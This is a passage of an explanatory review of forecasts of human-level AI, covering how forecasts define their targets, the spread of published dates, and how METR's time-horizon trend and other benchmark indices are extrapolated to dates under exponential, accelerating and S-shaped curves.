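# Timelines to human-level AI: benchmark extrapolation and analyses of unsolved capabilities

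## What is being forecast, and how far apart the dates are

Forecasts of human-level AI estimate when machines will match people across most intellectual work. AI researchers, company heads, professional forecasters and amateurs all publish them, often as "AGI timelines" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). By late 2026 the published dates ran from 2027 to the end of the century. The dates differ partly because forecasters disagree about the technology and partly because they are predicting different events.

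The systems at issue are mostly large language models, which are neural networks (programs with billions of adjustable numbers) that learn from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next. The better ones also write software, solve mathematical problems and operate other programs. Researchers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects, rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024. Language models drafted this review for the RAND Corporation, and its four authors checked and revised it.

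Developers improve models partly by scaling, which means training a larger network with more computing power and data. Each doubling of an input improves the model's predictions by a roughly constant fraction. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI* that this works best where success is indisputable, which helps explain the rapid progress in mathematics and programming. Developers can do a great deal of both without changing the architecture, the basic design that determines how a system stores information and learns. Forecasters disagree about whether today's architecture can reach human level at all.

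Trend extrapolation fits a curve to past benchmark results and extends it to a chosen threshold. The most popular series comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. The time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Forecasters who choose a time horizon that counts as human level can extend this trend to get a date.

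In difficulty-based analysis, forecasters instead list the capabilities AI still lacks and judge how hard each will be to obtain. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave such a list in April 2026. It included learning continuously from new experience, retaining information over long pieces of work, and reasoning without basic mistakes, according to *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026). Such a list need not imply a late date; in October Hassabis expected AGI in two to three years.

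### The targets

The narrowest target in common use is the automated coder, defined by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says an AI system meets this definition if the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Such a system might be useless at law or medicine. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines two more advanced targets. A company has a superhuman AI researcher when it would do better with only automated researchers than with the world's best human research team and no AI. A top-expert-dominating AI beats the top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

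Metaculus, a website that pools the predictions of volunteer forecasters, runs two well-known questions. The one on "weakly general AI" concerns a single system that can pass a text-based Turing test, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on the mathematics part of the SAT and master an old Atari game. The one on the "first general AI system", whose wording Longterm Wiki preserves, is harder. It requires a system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with images and audio, score highly on MMLU and a set of programming problems, and have enough robotic skill to assemble a complicated model car. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours objects that this test is too strict in some ways and too lenient in others. Robotics lags, so the model car could delay the date long after AI has taken over remote office jobs. But the question doesn't test long projects or original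 scientific ideas, so a system could pass and still be unable to do most of those jobs.

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed machine-learning researchers since 2016, asks about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks separately about full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. It tells respondents to consider only whether each is feasible, not whether the machines would be adopted.

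The most careful definition comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and superforecasters (generalists with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation". The system must beat those employees' 2025 performance on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks they do, and running it may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. However, a footnote on the same page describes the target as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

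Hassabis uses a different definition, which *'It's Soon'* (Free Press Journal, 2026) gives as the full range of human cognitive abilities. He proposes training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it derives general relativity, a test that very few employees in the 90th percentile would pass.

These targets also refer to different stages between a capability's creation and its economic effects. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is deployed in widely used products and when it measurably affects the economy. An automated coder could exist for months before outsiders heard of it. Metaculus requires a public announcement, and LEAP requires a product on sale at a tolerable price. The economic effects could take much longer. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity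 came two to four decades after its first adoption. Software spreads faster than wiring did, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, so the lag for AI may be far shorter. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

### The current dates

Several new forecasts appeared in the last quarter of 2026, and most gave early dates. In November, METR estimated that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research considerably, and Lifland and colleagues responded by moving their forecasts much earlier. Lifland's median date for a superhuman AI researcher went from about 2030 to 2027. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this change in *Quickly, There's No Time* but does not go quite so far himself. Inc. Russia reports that Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by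 2028 from 50% to 65%. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his annual *State of AI Report* with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) complains in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that Benaich gave no definition, so nobody will know how to score the prediction in a year.

The news site Cybernews also polled 103 AI researchers in early October, as Playtech reports in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). AGI here means a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said it already exists, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years, so the median answer falls between 2029 and 2031.

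For the older series, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives the automated-coder date, Metaculus's question list of 26 July 2026 gives the crowd's dates, and *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) reports the latest AI Impacts survey.

| Forecaster | Target | Date | Stated | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown | November 2026 | Trend extrapolation and a model of AI-assisted research |
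| Lifland and colleagues | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 | November 2026 | The same |
| Zvi | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% for 2027; something close to it likely by the end of 2028 | November 2026 | Judgement |
| Shane Legg, via Inc. Russia | AGI | 65% chance by 2028 | November 2026 | Judgement |
| Nathan Benaich, via Lee | AGI, no definition | 2027 | October 2026 | Judgement |
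| Demis Hassabis, via Tom's Guide | Full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | October 2026 | Judgement, with a list of missing capabilities |
| Cybernews poll, via Playtech | AGI at the level of a well-trained person | 2029–2031 (median respondent) | October 2026 | Survey |
| Kokotajlo, in Kokotajlo and colleagues | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (median) | April 2026 | Trend extrapolation |
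| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | July 2026 | Crowd forecast |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 | July 2026 | Crowd forecast |
| LEAP superforecasters, via the Forecasting Research Institute | AGI as LEAP defines it | 2047 (median, if before 2100) | April–May 2026 | Panel survey |
| LEAP experts, via the Forecasting Research Institute | AGI as LEAP defines it | 2050 (median, if before 2100) | April–May 2026 | Panel survey |
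| AI Impacts, via Portfolio | High-level machine intelligence | 2042 (50% date) | December 2024 | Survey |
| AI Impacts, via Portfolio | Full automation of labour | 2098 (50% date) | December 2024 | Survey |

Some of these dates are out of date. Kokotajlo's mid-2028 forecast for the automated coder hardly changed in August, but the November forecast for a superhuman AI researcher implies 2027 for the coder as well, since such a researcher would presumably have to be able to code. The LEAP panel answered half a year before METR's report, and the AI Impacts respondents almost two years before it. Not everyone accepts that the new evidence points to early dates. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the extrapolated benchmarks imply.

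### What the wording does

Forecast dates depend heavily on which question researchers are asked. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labour. The 69-year gap is puzzling because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too, so full automation should come no later. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to economic deployment, which they take full automation to require, but that explanation fails if respondents followed the instruction to ignore adoption. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large and suspect that definitions and phrasing account for some of it. Few respondents probably have a settled date in mind, so their answers may depend on what the wording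 makes them picture, such as a very capable machine for "every task" and surgeons and plumbers for "every occupation".

Estimates also shift, though by less, when the definition stays fixed. According to Sarma and colleagues, changes of framing alone move the estimate for a single target by 10 to 15 years, which is more than most of the yearly revisions that make headlines.

Both dates moved nearer in the latest round, which AI Impacts published in September 2026 from answers given in December 2024. The date for high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. The date for full automation went from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in the latest round. The gap between the two has narrowed from more than a century to 56 years, which is still far larger than the 19-year shift in the date for high-level machine intelligence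 since 2016. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and kept 1,580 respondents, after a response rate of only 10%. It thinks the leading AI companies are under-represented because their staff now publish less at the conferences used to compile the list.

LEAP asks panellists whether, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and if so in which year, rather than when AGI will exist. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 and expects colleagues to dispute it for three years should therefore answer 2048. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* acknowledges that survey designers often use such third-person questions to make candour easier, but the answers are then forecasts of other people's opinions.

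### What a median leaves out

A median date is the year by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. It doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. LEAP's median expert gives a median date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, so the middle half of that distribution alone covers 26 years.

LEAP's 2050 is also conditional. The median expert gives an 80% chance that the panel will recognise AGI before 2100, and 2050 is the halfway year only within that 80%. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 80% gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate because they combine medians of separate answers. The overall chance passes 50% around 2057 or 2058, so comparing LEAP's 2050 with an unconditional median, as most comparisons do, makes the panel's forecast look about seven years earlier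 than it is. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that the panel rules out AGI soon, when it gives about a 20% chance by 2039.

### Same definition, different decade

Sarma and colleagues sort forecasters by what they believe about the technology. "Scaling maximalists" think the present architecture can reach AGI with more computing power and some help from AI-assisted research, and they expect this in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Sarma and colleagues give Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, as an example. "Paradigm shift advocates" think the present architecture is missing something. The more hopeful expect targeted innovations to supply it and give dates from the mid-2030s to the 2040s, while the more sceptical expect AGI to require an entirely new approach and give dates in the 2050s or later. Yann LeCun, who holds that language models lack what human-level intelligence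 requires, belongs in this camp. "Economic skeptics" may accept an early date for the capability but still expect it to transform the economy only in the 2040s or later.

The scheme is useful, but it links the belief that something is missing too closely to a late date. Hassabis has a list of gaps and still forecasts 2028 or 2029. In the Cybernews poll, 52% of researchers thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, while 66% thought it already exists or will within five years. Those figures add up to 118%, so at least 18% of the respondents must hold both views, apparently because they expect the breakthrough soon.

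Definitions cannot explain the rest of the spread either, because harder targets don't consistently get later dates. High-level machine intelligence covers every task, including physical ones, yet its median date is eight years earlier than the median for LEAP's AGI, which excludes physical work. The gap between LEAP and the AI Futures Project is larger. The project gives a 35–65% chance before 2028 to an AI that beats the top experts at virtually everything, which is at least as hard to build as one that beats the 90th percentile in office work, as LEAP requires. LEAP's requirements about price and commercial release might explain a delay of a few years, but not two decades.

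Forecasts differ this much even within the LEAP panel, where everyone reads the same question. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, find that, across all the questions they asked, about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts is each expert's own uncertainty and about half is disagreement between experts. Forecasters who give late dates for AGI can still expect progress on benchmarks. LEAP's median expert sees a 50% chance that a model will complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, but allows another twenty years after that for AGI. Kokotajlo, in April, thought that a time horizon of one year at the same success rate would be enough for an automated coder, and expected that coder by mid-2028. Both are looking at METR's measurements. Why do they, and others who agree on what they are forecasting, give dates decades apart?

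## How a benchmark trend becomes a date

A forecaster who extends METR's trend needs the present time horizon, its doubling time and a target horizon. METR measures only the first two.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Most benchmarks report the share of tasks a model gets right. This makes it hard to compare models released years apart, because an early model scores near zero on a difficult test and a recent one scores near 100% on an easy test. METR chose task length as a common unit for both. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that AI agents (models equipped with software that lets them use tools and act repeatedly) seem to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills or knowledge needed for any single step.

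*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Rewriting a program that tests trading strategies to make it thirty times faster takes eight hours, and the longest task takes 30 hours. A computer can score all of the tasks.

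METR hired skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks. It timed more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, and rated each task by the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. (The geometric mean of two hours and eight hours is four hours, so one very slow attempt matters less than it would in an ordinary average.) For 21 tasks, the researchers had no human attempts and estimated the time themselves. On the two sets of longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Because the ratings exclude failed attempts, they are probably shorter than the time a typical professional would need.

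Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. If t is the time a task takes people and h is the model's time horizon, the fitted probability of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

When t equals h, t/h is 1, so p is 50% whatever the value of β. The time horizon h is therefore the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The number β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that the length at which models succeed 80% of the time is roughly a fifth of their 50% horizon, which implies a β of about 0.86. A model with a 40-hour horizon would then fail 20% of eight-hour tasks but still complete 36% of 80-hour tasks and 12% of 400-hour tasks.

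*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical re-analysis of METR's data, notes that METR uses a version of item-response theory, the method that designers of school and aptitude tests use to put people and questions on one scale. The usual version infers a question's difficulty from who gets it right. METR instead measures difficulty by how long a task takes humans, which gives the result a unit anyone can understand but works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. They generally are. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in models' average success, and the re-analysis also finds a good overall relationship, but with a kink between two and 30 minutes.

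A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an AI can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour task may take an agent far less than two hours. A model's even chance of success at its horizon is an average across tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, whose horizon was then a little over two hours, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also doesn't count a collection of short, independent tasks as one long task. It would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up.

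### How fast the horizon grows

METR plots each leading model's horizon against its release date. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so steady doubling appears as a straight line, and the slope of the best-fitting line gives the doubling time. In the original paper, the doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, released in 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. This is a 3,300-fold increase, or nearly 12 doublings in about six years.

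Kwa and colleagues trust this slope more than the horizon of any single model. Tasks that take people equally long vary widely in how hard they are for AI, and a suite that happens to contain many hard ones will make every model's horizon too short, which lowers the whole line without changing its slope. The uncertainty about the level is large for recent models, as the following values show. METR calculated those up to Claude Opus 4.5 on the enlarged suite of 228 tasks it introduced in January 2026, before it corrected a curve-fitting mistake that March. The value for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Timothy B. Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

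| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

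The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because METR had run short of hard tasks. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it passes to locate the 50% point, and Opus 4.6 passed some of the hardest in the suite. In January METR had increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger suite as nearly saturated. In May METR added a warning to its tracker that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

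METR replaced the suite in the autumn and published its results on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, present the results as evidence on how far public models could speed up AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new tasks include some that would take people far longer than anything in the old suite, and more open-ended ones, and that the models did worse on those that call for judgement. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays The Information's report of METR's main figures, recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

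That is about twice as fast as the seven months in the original paper, and slower than the 89 days that METR reported in January. All three figures can be right, because they describe different models over different periods. METR's January release gave the doubling time for three periods on both the old suite and the new one:

| Models included | Doubling time, 2025 suite | Doubling time, January 2026 suite |
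|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The rates differ mainly because growth has been uneven. GPT-4's horizon of about four minutes was some 120 times GPT-2's, an increase that took four years, or about seven months per doubling. The 600-fold increase from GPT-4 to a working week took three and a half years, or about four and a half months per doubling. A line fitted to the whole series averages the slow years with the fast ones. Leaving out the slow years makes the line steeper, but it then rests on fewer models, so one unusual release can tilt it more. In August 2025, before the change of suite, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 alone, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically.

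Changing the tasks also changes the slope of the trend line. METR's new estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 were 35% and 57% lower than the old ones, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were 55% and 11% higher. This made the line steeper, so the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The row for 2019 doesn't change because METR reused the earlier values for the oldest models instead of retesting them.

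Some of the faster growth is probably real. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds an acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best. Whether to extend the recent rate or the long-run one depends on why growth sped up. *METR Time Horizons* puts the current rate at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, but predicts a slower pace once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. That prediction supports using a longer doubling time than the latest one. If developers have instead found a lastingly better way to train models, it makes more sense to fit the trend only to data from 2024 onward.

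### From the growth rate to a date

With a doubling time in hand, the date takes one line of arithmetic:

date = start + doubling time × log₂(target horizon / present horizon)

The term log₂ is the number of times the present horizon has to double to reach the target. Suppose the present horizon is 40 hours and the target is a working month, or 167 hours. The target is 4.2 times as long, which takes 2.1 doublings. At 3.6 months each, that is about seven months, and at seven months each it is just over 14. A working year of 2,000 hours is 50 times the present horizon, or 5.6 doublings, which take 20 months at the faster rate and 40 months at the slower one. Counting from METR's report of 20 November 2026, the four rates give these dates:

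| Doubling time | Working month (167 hours) | Working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| 3.6 months | July 2027 | July 2028 |
| 131 days | August 2027 | November 2028 |
| 7 months | February 2028 | March 2030 |

Even for a year-long task, the fastest and slowest rates give dates less than two years apart. So if the line on METR's chart stays straight, disagreement about the doubling time accounts for very little of the gap between a forecast of 2028 and one of 2050, though it takes up much of the commentary on the chart.

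All the dates for a horizon of one working month are earlier than the range of mid-2028 to mid-2031 that Kwa and colleagues calculated in 2025. They extended a slower trend from models with horizons of under two hours.

The present horizon matters about as much as the rate. If it is 20 hours rather than about a working week of 40, every date moves one doubling time later. "About a working week" is a round number, and its error may be large. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. If the present figure is proportionally as uncertain, the true horizon could be 1.3 doublings lower or 2.5 doublings higher. At 3.6 months a doubling, the working year would then arrive up to four and a half months later or nine months earlier than in the table. At seven months a doubling, it could arrive up to nine months later or 17 months earlier. The choice of start date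 makes a smaller difference. METR's line uses release dates, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, so counting from the release would make every date two or three months earlier.

Published error bands often leave out part of this uncertainty. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, extends METR's trend to task lengths of a working day, week, month and year. It recalculates the trend line 10,000 times with different selections of models to see how much the dates vary, but warns that the resulting bands do not cover the uncertainty in METR's sample of tasks. Its dates assume that the trend continues and are not a forecast that AI will replace software products.

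Many objections to METR's measurements can be converted into delays with the same formula, and even a large error may move the date by only a year or two. Kwa and colleagues allow that their absolute figures could be wrong by a factor of ten. If real work is ten times as hard as the benchmark implies, AI needs another 3.3 doublings to reach any given mark, which adds 12 months at the faster rate and 23 months at the slower one. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds about 2.3 doublings, or eight to 16 months.

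### The choice of target

METR's data show how long various tasks take people and how often each model completes them. They don't establish what task length would make an AI the equal of a human worker, and further testing of AI models wouldn't either. A forecaster could defend a few weeks, because most employees seldom work longer than that without somebody checking what they have done, while another could choose several years because it can take that long to build a company or settle a scientific question.

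Kokotajlo's threshold for the automated coder is a time horizon of one year at 80% success. If the present 80% horizon is about eight hours, a fifth of the 50% horizon, that threshold is eight doublings away. At a constant 3.6 months per doubling, the trend would reach it in April 2029. His median is earlier, in mid-2028, so he must have been counting on the trend to steepen.

Longer targets also take forecasters beyond what METR can check. All the human work in the original study, from the three-second questions to the 30-hour projects, took 2,529 hours, little more than one person would spend on a single year-long task. Measuring a one-year horizon in the same way would require several people to spend a year on each of dozens of tasks, and the models being tested would be obsolete by the time they finished. METR can instead estimate how long the tasks would take, as it already did for most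 of the longest ones, but the horizons on the chart would then depend partly on judgment.

Choosing a much longer target task delays the date relatively little, because each doubling adds as much task length as all the earlier ones combined. For example, a single task that would take a person a 40-year career is 5.3 doublings beyond one that would take a working year. AI would reach it 19 months later at the faster rate, in 2030, or 37 months later at the slower rate, in 2033.

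The formula can also convert a date into a task length. If task length doubles every seven months, there is time for about 40 doublings before 2050, enough to turn a working week into a task that would take one person more than ten billion years. People who expect AGI in 2050 don't have such a task in mind, so they must think that the trend will slow down, that success on these tasks is poor evidence of ability at real work, or that AGI requires something the tasks don't test.

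### Trends with other marks

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, publishes a second trend that forecasters often extend. Its capability index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Epoch estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability together, based on which models do well on which benchmarks, so it can compare two models even if they have no benchmark in common. GPT-4 scores about 126, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-6 Astra scores 167.

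The index has no human-level mark. Nobody knows what a competent professional would score, or whether one number could describe a person, whose strengths are distributed so differently from an AI's. Differences between scores are also hard to interpret. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability works like temperature, where one more degree is always the same amount of heat. A five-point gain at the top of the index could be a much bigger or smaller improvement than the same gain lower down.

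Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch tried six models on tasks from its staff's work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. If the index has a point that corresponds to an Epoch employee, it is presumably above the current highest score, but the result doesn't show how far above.

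Forecasters get round this by converting the index into time horizons. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon at 80% success. The best score rose by 17 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, which is 3.4 doublings, or one every 3.8 months. That is very close to METR's latest figure. Benjamin Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, also close to METR's estimate of a working week. Because the rule of thumb comes from models that METR had already measured, forecasters can use the index to confirm that progress has continued at a similar pace, but not as independent evidence that METR's hours are right.

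In an earlier extrapolation, from 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast when companies could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the industrial revolution. She estimated how much computation the training would need, using the human brain as a guide. She then projected when a developer could pay for it, based on falling hardware prices, more efficient training methods and growing budgets. Her median date was around 2050.

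Cotra used the brain to estimate how much computation training an AI would take, but different methods gave enormously different answers. A brain performs perhaps 10²⁴ operations between birth and adulthood. If training an AI instead has to repeat the work of evolution, the total is more like 10⁴¹, the computation performed by all the nervous systems in our ancestry. Cotra spread her probability over these two estimates and four others, with most of it on intermediate ones based on how much data a neural network comparable to the brain would need.

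Cotra's lowest and highest marks are 17 powers of ten apart, or about 56 doublings. She expected computing power per dollar to double about every two and a half years, and training methods to improve at a broadly similar pace. Together these amount to 0.8 doublings a year, so without bigger budgets, the choice between the two marks would move the date by about 70 years. By contrast, the usual marks on METR's scale are only a few doublings apart, and each doubling takes months.

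### The case for extrapolating

People who extend METR's trend can point out that the horizon kept doubling even as developers changed their methods. GPT-2 only continued a piece of text. Later developers trained models to follow instructions, then used reinforcement learning to train them to reason through problems, and built software around them that let them run programs and correct their own work. The horizon sometimes doubled faster than the original trend, but never much more slowly for long. METR compared several curves for the period up to March 2025, and an exponential fits far better than a linear or hyperbolic one.

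The exponential trend also holds when METR changes the success threshold or the tasks. The doubling time was 204 days at 80% success and 207 days at 50%. Kwa and colleagues also found exponential growth on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from public software projects with time estimates made by other people, though the doubling time there was only about 70 days. METR has found similar exponential trends in other domains, at very different absolute levels. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord lists several limitations of the tasks but thinks the clarity of the trend line suggests that METR "is measuring something real".

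Supporters value this method most because it needs no theory of intelligence. They do not have to know which abilities AI lacks, or how engineers will supply them, because a missing ability makes models fail tasks and so already shortens their horizons. In a sample of failed runs, Kwa and colleagues attributed 12 of 31 failures by a version of GPT-4 to repeating an action that didn't work, compared with two of 32 by o1, a reasoning model released about a year later. In 2023 an analyst could reasonably have listed "learning from its own mistakes" as a missing capability and wondered how many years it would take. A forecaster who only extended the trend line would have correctly expected longer horizons without considering that question.

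Even opponents acknowledge how influential METR's chart has become. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that it shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers, but he quotes the AI Futures Project calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The project is only comparing it with other benchmarks, and it is hard to name a better one. But the argument from failed tasks covers only abilities that the tasks require. If some work needs an ability that no task in METR's suite requires, the horizon can keep doubling while AI still lacks that ability.

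## Whether the trend stays straight, steepens or levels off

Extending METR's line at a fixed doubling time assumes that developers will need as long to get from a one-week horizon to two weeks as from half a week to one. Later doublings might instead take less time, because somebody who can run a two-week project has few new skills to learn for a four-week one, or more time, because money or computing power runs short. METR's results so far are compatible with a straight trend, a slight steepening or a slight levelling off. For distant targets, the forecast date can depend more on which of these is assumed than on the doubling time.

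### Three curves through the same points

The exponential curve is

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/T)

where h₀ is the present horizon, t is the time from now and T is the doubling time. Every doubling takes equally long. The work behind a doubling may still be getting harder, provided that developers add money, computing power and researchers fast enough to compensate.

In the usual faster-than-exponential curve, each doubling takes a fixed fraction r of the time the last one took. If r is 0.9 and the first doubling takes 3.6 months, the second takes 3.2 months and the third 2.9. The first n doublings together take

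T × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

and solving this for the horizon gives

h(t) = h₀ × (1 − (1 − r)t/T)^(ln 2 / ln r)

However large n becomes, the total time never exceeds T/(1 − r), which is 36 months in this example. The curve reaches an infinite horizon at that point. The assumption is that longer tasks demand fewer and fewer additional skills.

An S-shaped, or logistic, curve has a ceiling H:

h(t) = H / (1 + (H/h₀ − 1) × 2^(−t/T))

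Far below its ceiling, a logistic curve is almost identical to an exponential. Growing from an eighth of the ceiling to a quarter takes 1.2 times the original doubling time, and growing from a quarter to a half takes 1.6 times. The next doubling is never completed, because the curve approaches the ceiling without reaching it. A logistic curve suits a forecaster who thinks that there is a limit to what present methods can achieve.

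Starting from a 40-hour horizon on 20 November 2026 and a first doubling of about 3.6 months, the three curves give these dates:

| Target horizon | Exponential | Each doubling 10% quicker | S-shaped, with a ceiling of two working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month | July 2027 | June 2027 | July 2027 |
| Working year | July 2028 | March 2028 | November 2028 |
| 40-year career | March 2030 | December 2028 | Never |

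The shape of the curve hardly affects the forecast date if the threshold is tasks that take a working month, and it moves the date by eight months if they take a working year. It makes a large difference only for forecasters who require much longer tasks or think the ceiling is low.

Past results are a poor guide to the trend's shape. In mid-2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, fitted two steepening curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points. Both fitted about equally well, but one reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months at that date.

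Ceilings are even harder to fit. On an S-shaped curve, growth at one tenth of the ceiling is only 10% slower than at the start, and METR's measurements are much too noisy to show that difference. *AI 2027* had this problem with RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks on which it put the best human's score at 1.5. It assumed that AI scores would level off at 2.0 and reported that any ceiling between 1.75 and 2.25 gave similar dates. But all of those ceilings are above the human score, and a ceiling of 1.4 would have meant that AI never matched the best human. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, it was barely above the scores AI had already achieved.

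METR's November results rule out any ceiling on the time horizon below about a working week. They also show no sign of a higher ceiling, since the horizon has recently been doubling faster than its long-run rate. Anyone who expects the trend to level off therefore needs a reason other than the trend data, such as a shortage of computing power or a capability that current methods can't supply.

### The *AI 2027* model and its critic

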